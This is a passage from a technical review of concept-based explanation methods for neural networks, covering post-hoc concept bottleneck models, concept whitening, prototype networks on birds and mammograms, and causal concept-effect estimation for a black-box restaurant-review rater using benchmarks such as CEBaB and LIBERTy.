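| None | 62.0% |
| Random deletions | 60.4% |
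| Deletions by users | 71.9% |
| Deletions chosen using the test data | 74.0% |
| Retraining on images like the test images | 82.4% |

Each participant's deletions improved accuracy on average. With a residual term, the deletions helped almost as much as without one, raising accuracy from 64.2% to 73.6%. In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted the misleading concept themselves and rescaled the other weights. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points without a residual term and by 5.8 points with one. The researchers suggest that the residual term still carried information about the deleted concept.

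In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of editing, but they broadly confirmed the original study's other main claims. In their user study, users' deletions lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly below the result of random deletions. The replication may have reported accuracy over all five classes, which also started at around 80% in the original study, instead of accuracy for the affected class. This would explain the higher starting point but not the fall, since the original edits mostly improved accuracy over all classes too.

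Editing is therefore unproven, and it can remove only concepts that are on the list. If a skin classifier had learned to associate rulers in the photograph with cancer, a user could not remove that association by editing, because the list contains only eight medical signs.

### How many labels the method saves

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that an ordinary CBM needs 20 times as many concept labels to match a post-hoc CBM. They tested this only on CUB, with the same frozen backbone for both models and concept images from CUB, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of taking concepts from another dataset. With 100 images for each of 112 concepts, the post-hoc CBM uses 11,200 labels. By that ratio, the ordinary CBM needs 224,000, which is 2,000 photographs labelled for all 112 concepts. With all the labels, the ordinary CBM reached 62.9% accuracy, about four points more than the post-hoc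 CBM.

The saving in labels looks larger on CUB than it is, because labelling each species once takes only twice as many judgements as the post-hoc CBM uses. Skin lesions with the same diagnosis can show different signs, so they can't be labelled once per diagnosis, and the saving could be real. Eight concepts with 100 images each need at most 800 labels, which Derm7pt already has.

### Why random directions can work as well

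Like a VLM-CBM, a post-hoc CBM can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, post-hoc CBMs with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. They found the same pattern on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset.

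The reason is that a classifier can often undo the projection. Suppose a backbone has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the original malignancy score is *a*₁ − *a*₂. Two arbitrary directions, which someone has named "veil" and "streaks", give these scores:

veil = *a*₁ + 2*a*₂

streaks = 3*a*₁ + *a*₂

A new classifier can give "streaks" a weight of 0.6 and "veil" a weight of −0.8:

0.6 × (3*a*₁ + *a*₂) − 0.8 × (*a*₁ + 2*a*₂) = *a*₁ − *a*₂

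It has recovered the original score exactly, so it is just as accurate. Its explanation, that streaks suggest cancer and a veil suggests a harmless lesion, is meaningless because neither direction is related to the concept it is named after.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but these tend to vary together. Suppose they vary in only *m* independent ways, so that *a* = *Uz* for a list *z* of *m* numbers. If the rows of *P* are *K* random directions, the concept scores are *s* = *PUz*. As long as *K* is at least *m*, the final classifier can almost certainly recover *z*:

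*z* = (*PU*)⁺*s*

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by *PU*. The classifier can rebuild the activations from *z* and apply the original rule. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one, the number of random directions needed still grows mainly with *m*, and only logarithmically with the number of activations. A sufficiently flexible final classifier can recover the activations approximately from those directions.

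*Concepts from Representations* (2026), which extracts the concepts for a post-hoc CBM from image encoders' own activations, found that accuracy rises with more concepts and nearly levels off at 300. Accuracy rises similarly with random directions, so a graph of accuracy against the number of concepts is, on its own, little evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

The test with random directions is worth running on the HAM10000 task too, although Schmalwasser and colleagues did not test skin lesions. Even eight directions may carry enough hidden information to produce a high score, because the task has only two answers and the backbone has already learned to separate them. If several sets of eight random directions also reach an AUC close to 0.947, the high score is no evidence for the concepts.

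### Concepts learned from distant images

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested what accuracy can miss using Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture. The task was to name all three for a single object, such as a red striped square. They learned the concept directions from four sets of correctly labelled images, then measured task accuracy twice, once with a final classifier that learned its own weights and once with one that applied the true rule linking concepts to classes.

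| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Task accuracy, learned classifier | Task accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

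The abstract patterns are the closest parallel to borrowing concepts from a very different dataset. The directions worked well on the patterns, but the concept scores were so poor that applying the true rule to them named only 21% of the objects correctly. The learned classifier was still always right, because it had found weights that worked despite the wrong scores.

The directions with 70% concept accuracy support the true rule almost perfectly, while those with 77% do not. This is probably because the directions in the 70% case were right and only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong. Their average cosine similarity to reference directions learned from the task's own images was 0.97, compared with 0.47 for the directions learned from patterns. A shifted cut-off can lower concept accuracy without changing the order of the scores, so readers should also check a measure that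 doesn't depend on the cut-off, such as AUC.

The hospital could use the checklist behind Derm7pt to run a rough version of the true-rule test. It would apply the checklist to its model's concept scores and to human labels, then compare the accuracy of the two. A large gap would suggest that the concept scores are wrong, even if the learned classifier does well.

### Random and systematic label errors

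Instead of borrowing labels, one can have a vision-language model label the classifier's own images. This avoids the mismatch between datasets but adds labelling errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested this approach on Elements, and compared it with using true labels with 25% flipped at random.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned classifier | Task accuracy, true rule |
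|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Random errors did almost no harm, while the models' errors did a lot. The mathematical condition is that the errors must be unrelated to the activations. If *δₖ(x)* is the label error for concept *k* and *fⱼ(x)* is activation *j*, training on the faulty labels gives the same directions as training on the true ones when

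E[*δₖ(x)* · *fⱼ(x)*] = 0 for every *k* and *j*

Suppose one activation responds to blue tones and is 1 for two blue photographs and −1 for two others. If a labeller wrongly reports a veil in one blue photograph and misses a veil in the other, its errors of 1 and −1 cancel. If it wrongly reports a veil in both, the errors add up to 2, and training shifts the "veil" direction towards "blue".

Random flips don't strictly meet this condition, because they can only change "present" to "absent" or "absent" to "present". When 25% of labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The scores move towards 0.5, but a cut-off there still separates the two groups.

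When the true labels are known for some images, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by the average correlation between their errors and the activations. On Elements, Grounding DINO ranks best (0.142), ahead of CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). But its labels gave by far the worst result with the true rule, probably because it often missed concepts that were present. The differences in correlation are tiny, and the ranking doesn't account for how many errors each model makes. Checking how often each model finds a concept that is present would have been more useful.

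### Checking whether two datasets match

Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a check for borrowed concepts that needs no concept labels for the task's own images. It trains a classifier to guess which dataset an image comes from. If the classifier does little better than chance, the network represents the two datasets similarly, and a direction learned from one should carry over to the other. A hospital could run the check as follows:

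1. Take the Derm7pt images that define the "veil" direction and an equal number of random images from the hospital classifier's own data.
2. Run them all through the backbone and record the activations in the layer where the concepts will go.
3. Set aside some images from each dataset for testing, with no patient in both the training and test parts.
4. Train a linear classifier on the rest to tell the datasets apart, and measure its error rate *ε* on the test images.
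5. Compute the divergence *d* = 2(1 − 2*ε*).
6. Repeat for each concept, and for any other dataset that could supply the labels, then prefer the dataset with the lowest average.

An error rate of 50% gives a divergence of 0, 10% gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2. Schmalwasser and colleagues take the images without the concept from the task's dataset, but someone would then have to confirm that the concept is absent from them. Taking the images with and without the concept from Derm7pt is simpler.

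The check rests on a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that are trained on one dataset and used on another:

concept error on the task's images ≤ concept error on the borrowed images + *d*/2 + two further terms

The bound's other terms cover the uncertainty from small samples and the error of the best single rule for both datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat that second term as negligible because they assume a concept means the same in both datasets. With a divergence of 1.6, the bound allows the concept error to rise by 80 percentage points, so it is useless as a guarantee. The divergence can still rank datasets. Its correlation with the actual change in concept error was above 0.9 across pairs of Elements datasets and above 0.85 for CUB and Broden, but the CUB and Broden figure comes from only four combinations, two of which compare a dataset with itself.

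For skin lesions, the divergence could be high even if the "veil" direction works in both datasets, because the two clinics' cameras may give their photographs different colours. A low divergence could also be misleading if the two groups of dermatologists disagree about what counts as a veil. The check is quick enough to run first, but it doesn't replace a test on some of the hospital's own images, labelled by a dermatologist.

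### Concept whitening

If the hospital may retrain its network, it can build borrowed concepts into the backbone instead. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one of the network's normalisation layers, which keep activations on a common scale, with a layer that computes

*z′* = *QᵀW*(*z* − *μ*)

Subtracting the average *μ* centres the activations, and *W* rescales them and removes the correlations between them. The rotation *Q* then turns the axes so that each concept's images score highly on that concept's axis. Training alternates between the task's images and the concept images, which can come from another dataset. For an already trained network, one more pass through the data was enough, and accuracy on a large scene dataset stayed within a percentage point of the original.

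In a test on 9,058 images of skin lesions, balanced accuracy was 72.3% with whitening and 71.7% without. The dataset already recorded the two concepts, patient age under 20 and lesion size of at least 10 mm. Chen and colleagues measured each axis's importance by how much the model's loss increased when they shuffled the values on that axis. Age had no effect, while size mattered more than about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis had no name but seemed to respond to lesion borders.

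This shows the main difference from a bottleneck. The named axes are easy to inspect, but the network can still base its answer on the other 510. Whitening also forces the axes to be uncorrelated, which is a poor fit for signs that often occur together. Chen and colleagues suggest relaxing that requirement in future versions.

### Copying the old classifier in terms of concepts

A hospital that must keep its classifier unchanged can build a concept-based copy to explain it. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, predict each concept from the network layer that represents it best, then fit a decision tree or a linear classifier to those concept predictions. Unlike a post-hoc CBM, the copy is trained to reproduce the network's predictions instead of the correct labels. Its fidelity is the share of images on which its prediction matches the network's.

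Fidelity was at least 99% on simple synthetic shapes but 74% on CUB. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network uses information outside the named concepts. That is plausible, but the copy also got at least four of the 112 concepts wrong in a quarter of the test photographs, and those errors may explain some of the disagreement.

The copy needs concept labels for part of the network's training data (15 photographs per species in the CUB test), and the skin classifier's training data has none. The hospital could instead use the Derm7pt directions to fit a post-hoc CBM to its old classifier's answers. The fidelity would show how well the CBM imitates the old classifier, but not whether the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after.

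## Bird species and mammograms: learned prototypes instead of named concepts

A prototype network suits developers who can train a new model but have no concept labels, if their users would accept an example in place of a name. It matches parts of a new photograph to parts of training photographs, as in "this head looks like that head". *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"). ProtoPNet learns its prototypes from class labels alone, although the main bird experiments also used the dataset's bounding boxes to crop each photograph to the bird.

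### From a photograph to a similarity score

ProtoPNet classifies a bird in five steps:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a patch embedding, a list of at least 128 activations for roughly that part of the picture.
2. The network compares every patch with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten per species. Each prototype is a list of the same length as a patch embedding, and the comparison gives the squared distance *d* between the two lists.
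3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, *s* = log[(*d* + 1) / (*d* + *ε*)], where *ε* is a small constant that keeps the score finite when *d* is zero.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, a step called max pooling. A hooked beak therefore counts wherever it appears in the picture.
5. A linear layer computes each species' score as a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarity scores.

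Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers, a "head" prototype is (0.8, 0.3) and *ε* is 0.0001. Three patches then get these scores, using natural logarithms:

| Patch | Embedding | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | log(1.05 / 0.0501) = 3.04 |
| Wing | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Background | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53 | 1.06 |

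Max pooling keeps 3.04. A perfect match would score 9.21.

In an example from Chen and colleagues' paper, a new photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for a head prototype of its species and 4.4 for a wing prototype. The user sees both prototypes, with a box around the matching part of the new photograph. The box is approximate because a patch embedding in a deep network can also depend on pixels well outside its cell.

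### How the prototypes become real patches

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to minimise

classification loss + *λ*₁ · Clst + *λ*₂ · Sep

Clst is the average, over all training photographs, of the smallest distance between any patch of a photograph and any prototype of its species. Minimising it gives every photograph at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. Sep is the negative of the same average for prototypes of other species, so minimising it pushes those prototypes away from the photograph's patches. During this stage the final layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species.

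At this point a prototype is a list of numbers not yet linked to any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it doesn't change the correct predictions that the network made with enough confidence.

The third stage retrains only the final layer and pushes its negative weights towards zero. Explanations then depend more on resemblance to the chosen species than on a lack of resemblance to others.

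### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same backbones and the same cropped photographs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Using prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and raised it with the two VGG backbones. Without cropping, the three ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues tested were four to six points less accurate. Adding the scores of three networks raised accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8%, but the user then has 30 prototypes per species to look at instead of ten.

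Some prototypes are patches of background. Chen and colleagues remove a prototype if its nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, which eliminates prototypes of ordinary sky and leaves. This rule would miss a background that occurs with only one species, which is more harmful because the network can use it as a shortcut.

### Steering the prototypes on mammograms

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) found such shortcuts in *IAIA-BL* when they applied ProtoPNet to mammograms (breast X-rays). The task was to classify the edge of a mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (spiky), since spikes are a sign of cancer. ProtoPNet had high validation accuracy, but its prototypes responded to medically irrelevant regions. More data might have helped, but only 516 of the team's 1,136 images showed one of the three edge types.

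Instead, a radiologist marked the informative part of the edge on 30 images. For each marked image, training added the penalty

Σ (own type) ‖*m* ⊙ *Aⱼ*‖ + Σ (other types) ‖*Aⱼ*‖

Here *Aⱼ* is the map of prototype *j*'s similarity scores across the image. The mask *m* is 0 inside the radiologist's marks and 1 outside them, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. A "spiky" prototype adds to the penalty wherever it responds if the mass is smooth, but only where it responds outside the marks if the mass is spiky. For images without detailed marks, the penalty used a rough box around the mass instead.

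IAIA-BL also replaced max pooling with the average of the top 5% of similarity scores, because spikes can occur all around a mass. The table compares IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and with an ordinary network explained by two heat-map methods. The last two rows show how much of the most strongly highlighted area was in the right place.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
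| AUC for the type of edge | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Highlighted area inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Highlighted area inside the marked edge | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

The AUCs come from 78 test images, too few to distinguish the three models. The highlighted areas changed much more. Some improvement was likely, because training penalised almost exactly what these rows measure, but it still matters because a prototype that responds to healthy tissue is useless to a radiologist. More than half of the highlighted area still lay outside the marked edge.

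A last layer then predicted cancer from the three edge scores alone, with an AUC of 0.84. An ordinary network that used the whole image reached 0.87, and radiologists with more information than the model reached 0.91. Barnett and colleagues point out that doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so a probability alone rarely changes what happens next. The reasons behind the prediction may be more useful.

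This design still needs concept labels, because the three edge types are named concepts that a radiologist labelled for every image. IAIA-BL is therefore a small concept bottleneck model in which prototypes explain each concept score. A hospital without those labels could train prototypes directly on "benign" and "malignant", but it would have to work out what each prototype meant.

### When similar activations don't look similar

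A prototype explanation makes sense only if patches with similar embeddings also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that patches with similar embeddings can look different to people, and that patches that look alike can have dissimilar embeddings.

They first added noise too faint for people to see, which made a ProtoPNet match a "head" prototype to a bird's stomach. On 200 correctly classified photographs, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to a wrong place. At least one moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93% with a ResNet-34. Training on noisy images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

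Noise of this kind takes a deliberate attack, but careless data collection could cause the problem in their other experiment. They saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left the other 100 species alone. The networks named 80–82% of test birds correctly when the test photographs had the same compression, but only 45–50% when none were compressed. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species, while the explanations still showed heads and wings. A hospital could create the same problem by collecting its cancer cases from one scanner and its healthy cases from another.

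Compressing training photographs of all species at random fixes the compression problem with little loss of accuracy. When Hoffmann and colleagues did this, accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76–78%, within two points of networks trained normally. But the developer has to suspect compression first, and can't detect it from the prototypes.

### What people make of the explanations

The Merlin users in the first section liked the idea of prototypes. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether actual prototypes help people judge a model's answers. They recruited 50 online workers for each combination of method and task, and hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds. The methods included ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and Grad-CAM and BagNet, which produce heat maps.

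| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people believed | 73.2% | 66.0% | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Wrong answers that people believed | 53.6% | 62.8% | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| People picked the right answer out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% | 71.2% | 45.6% |

People believed more than half of the model's wrong answers with every method. ProtoPNet misled them least, but Grad-CAM was clearly better when they had to choose among four explained answers. The last row, which shows the results of that four-answer test, covers only photographs the model had classified correctly. The study didn't run the test for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs the model got wrong, where a user needs the most help.

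The workers also rated how similar each prototype was to its match. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, where a negative value means agreement. They conclude that there is a gap between the workers' ratings and the model's scores because neither correlation is statistically significant. But the significance levels are consistent with a comparison of only about ten points, which could easily have missed a moderate agreement. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore weak for ProtoPNet, though it is good for ProtoTree.

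*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which vary a lot from person to person. HIVE also hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so people did not follow the process the model uses. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because their pilot participants found the full version too complex. Both sides may be right, but if ordinary users can't follow the full display, that is a problem for the method too.

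Tests with specialists are still rare. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists scored ten prototypes from a ProtoPNet for breast tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. They found the benign prototypes more clinically acceptable than the malignant ones, a weakness in a tool meant to find cancer. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging in *Deep Prototype Learning*. Only 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

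### Correcting and improving prototypes

One practical advantage of prototypes over heat maps is that a person can go through the whole list and reject the bad ones. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool for this called ProtoPDebug. It shows the user each prototype on the training images that activate it most strongly, and the user marks patches to forbid or keep. Further training penalises prototypes that resemble a forbidden patch and rewards those that resemble a kept one. The user repeats the process until nothing looks wrong.

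In one test, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of three of five bird species. One marked example per square was enough for ProtoPDebug to match a network trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL's penalty didn't achieve this even with marks on every training image. ProtoPDebug applies a forbidden square to every photograph, whereas each mark in IAIA-BL applies directly only to its own image.

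Real backgrounds took more work to correct. On five species chosen because their backgrounds misled the network, a new prototype showing a chain appeared after one showing tree branches was removed. After two rounds of corrections, all the prototypes were acceptable and the average F1 score had risen from 0.56 to 0.62.

On chest X-rays, corrections raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from other sources. Bontempelli and colleagues call this a substantial improvement. If the score is for the positive class, though, labeling every image as COVID-19 would score 0.51, so the corrected model may still be close to useless.

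ProtoPDebug also works only if the user can see the problem. It would not have helped with the JPEG files, because a prototype that responds to compression still looks like a bird's head.

Other work tries to make the prototypes themselves clearer. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that shows several training patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to guess what the patches have in common. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that mixes several ideas. A species' ten prototypes often show much the same thing, so Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, cluster the features of a large pretrained vision model to find distinct parts for each class.

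### Discovered concepts built into the model

A developer without labels can also have the network form its own concepts during training. The network then computes its answer from these concepts, whereas ACE and CRAFT find clusters in a classifier that is already trained. In the self-explaining neural network (SENN, 2018), one part computes concept scores *cᵢ(x)* and another computes how relevant each concept is to the input, *θᵢ(x)*. The answer score is Σᵢ *θᵢ(x)* · *cᵢ(x)*. With concept scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and relevances of 2 and −1, the answer score is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. To keep the concepts informative, a decoder reconstructs the input from their scores, and training penalizes its errors. Training also penalizes relevances that change abruptly between similar inputs, since otherwise the relevances could do most of the classifying.

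BotCL ("Bottleneck Concept Learner", 2023) uses reconstruction for simple images such as handwritten digits. Photographs contain too much detail to rebuild from a few concept scores, so for them training instead pushes two photographs of the same class towards similar scores and two of different classes towards different ones. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) goes back to reconstruction but rebuilds a pretrained network's summary of the photograph instead of its pixels. It assigns each part of a photograph to one of at most 16 concepts, chosen from a shared list of 1,024. On ImageNet this gave 83.2% accuracy, against 83.4% for the pretrained network alone. However, the decoder is a small transformer, so the step from concepts to answer is harder to follow than ProtoPNet's weighted sum.

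Discovered concepts make more sense than prototypes when many classes share the same parts, because one "wheel" concept can serve every type of vehicle, while ProtoPNet learns separate prototypes for each class. They also suit properties that no single patch can show, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. But *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* rates models that discover their own concepts as less trustworthy than those trained on concept labels, because nobody controls what they learn. Prototypes have the same weakness, but projection at least ties each one to a specific training image, which a radiologist can look up and compare with the patient's.

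## Restaurant reviews: a model reachable only through its inputs and outputs

Suppose a booking site rents a language model that rates restaurant reviews from one to five stars. The site sends a review over the internet and gets back a rating, sometimes with a probability for each number of stars. The site wants to know how much the ratings depend on what a review says about the food, the service, the ambiance and the noise.

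Most of the methods in the earlier sections can't be used here because they need the model's activations or a different model. The site can only compare the ratings of reviews that differ in a concept, or change the concept in a review and see whether the rating changes.

### Association and effect

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, propose measures of the first kind. The user needs examples with concept labels and the model's yes-or-no answer to each. Let *h(x)* be 1 for a positive answer and −1 for a negative one, and let *c(x)* be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. Two of the measures are

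necessity = E[*c(x)* | *h(x)* = 1]

sufficiency = E[*h(x)* | *c(x)* = 1]

Necessity is high if most positively rated reviews praise the service, and sufficiency is high if most reviews that praise the service get a positive rating. Both require just one query per labelled review, but they measure only association.

Suppose the model looks only at the food and gives five stars if it is good and two if it is bad. Good food and good service often occur together in the site's 100 reviews:

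| | Good food | Bad food | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 40 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Bad service | 10 | 40 | 2.6 |

Reviews that describe good service get 1.8 more stars on average, and if five stars counts as positive, the necessity and sufficiency of good service are both 0.6. But rewriting the reviews to make rude waiters friendly would not change any of the ratings.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure that avoids this error. The causal concept effect of a concept *C* on a model *f* is

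CaCE(*C*, *f*) = E[*f(x)* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f(x)* | do(*C* = 0)]

The term do(*C* = 1) means making the concept present and leaving everything else unchanged, instead of selecting examples that already have it. In the table, making the service good in all 100 reviews leaves 50 with good food and 50 with bad food, so the average rating is 3.5. Making the service bad in all of them also gives 3.5, so the effect is zero.

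Goyal and colleagues showed the difference on pictures of coloured bars. A network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network learned to ignore colour, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. They suspect that the correlation caused this score. A tiny but consistent sensitivity to colour could also have produced it.

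Changing one concept and nothing else is the difficult part. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs that differ in one concept, but a generator can learn the same correlations and add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. With text, a person can rewrite the sentence to change only that concept.

### Reviews rewritten by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit had one goal, such as making the comment on the service positive. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review with a friendly waiter. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including the edits. Five workers labelled each aspect of a text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and five gave the whole text a star rating. The majority label matched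 the goal for 99% of the edits.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the stars. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

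Abraham and colleagues describe the two columns as well aligned, which is true for food and noise, but the model reacts to service about 45% more strongly than people do. The booking site could learn the same about its rented model using only edited reviews and their ratings.

Few users can pay for thousands of edits, so CEBaB mainly serves to test methods that estimate the effects without them. For a review *x* and its human-edited version *x′*, the reference effect is *f(x′)* − *f(x)*, a list of five changes in probability. If *e(x)* is a method's estimate, its error is

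error = average of dist(*f(x′)* − *f(x)*, *e(x)*)

The benchmark uses three distances to compare the estimated effect with the true one. Suppose there are only two ratings, the true effect is (0.5, −0.5) and the estimate is (0.2, −0.2). The cosine distance is 0 because both point in the same direction. The difference in length is 0.42 because the estimate is too small. The Euclidean distance, which reflects both direction and size, is also 0.42.

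### A simple baseline against TCAV

Matching was the simplest method in the comparison. To estimate the effect of better service on the lobster review, it finds another real review that praises the food, ambiance and service and doesn't mention noise, then subtracts one rating from the other. A separate classifier predicts the aspect labels.

For BERT, matching was the best method overall, beating TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM, which trains a new version of the model to ignore a concept. Only two other methods equalled the best result on any of the distances: INLP, which erases a concept from the activations, and S-Learner, which fits a simple classifier from the aspect labels to the model's ratings.

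The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage because TCAV, unlike matching, does not use the direction of the change, such as negative to positive. TCAV also measures sensitivity to a small shift in the activations, which may not predict the effect of rewriting a sentence. The result is still encouraging for the booking site, because matching and S-Learner need only the model's outputs, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP need its weights.

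### Training a proxy

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a second model, the proxy, to predict what the original model would output for an edited review. The proxy starts as a copy of the original model. It is trained to match the original model's output on an ordinary review and, when a marker such as "service to positive" is added to that review, to match the original model's output on the edited version. After training, the proxy can estimate how an edit to a new review would change the original model's output, without needing the edited text.

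On BERT, this reduced the Euclidean error to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. The error was 0.63 when the training pairs came from matching instead of human edits. Edits by the language model GPT-3, prompted with human examples, were usually only slightly worse than the best proxy.

Poeta and colleagues put causal proxy models in the same category as the causal concept effect, but the two methods need different access. A causal proxy model starts from the original model's weights, which the booking site doesn't have. Its training objectives use only the original model's outputs, so the site could try starting from another model, but Wu and colleagues' results don't show how well that would work. The site would also need many training pairs (Wu and colleagues had 19,684 from human edits).

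### Edits by a language model

A language model can also write the edits. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT which aspect to change and which to hold fixed, then compared the explained model's outputs for the original and edited reviews. This requires access only to the explained model's inputs and outputs. With three examples in the prompt, the average error on CEBaB over five explained models was 0.30, compared with 0.58 for matching on aspect labels and 0.28 for a small model trained on human edits.

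Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster, and averaging over several matches makes it more accurate. Using ten matches instead of one reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.49. Gat and colleagues also trained a network to find better matches, which brought the error with ten matches down to 0.46.

A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy*, reverses the ranking. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three datasets of longer texts, averaging over 300 words: descriptions of symptoms, personal statements from job applicants, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. They wrote rules for how the concepts influence each other, then had GPT-4o write a text from each set of concept values. To create the reference version of a text, they changed one concept, used the rules to update any concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

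The table compares four methods on the two benchmarks. Errors are averages over the three distances and five explained models, which differ between the benchmarks, so errors can be compared only within a column. The last column shows how often a method puts the effects of two changes in the right order.

| Method | CEBaB error | LIBERTy error | LIBERTy right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 49% |
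| Match on predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.45 | 69% |
| Match on general text similarity | 0.59 | 0.49 | 65% |
| Match with a network trained on the task | 0.66 | 0.34 | 74% |

Gat and colleagues proved that estimates from edits rank effects correctly if the edits are right on average. But on LIBERTy, the ranking was right about as often as random guessing would be.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models do well on CEBaB because they imitate human editors, who wrote the reference texts. LIBERTy is instead biased toward matching, which picks from texts produced by the same process as the reference texts. In the job applicant data, for example, gender affects education and work experience, so changing the gender can change those too. The editing prompt allowed such changes, but the language model still had to guess them.

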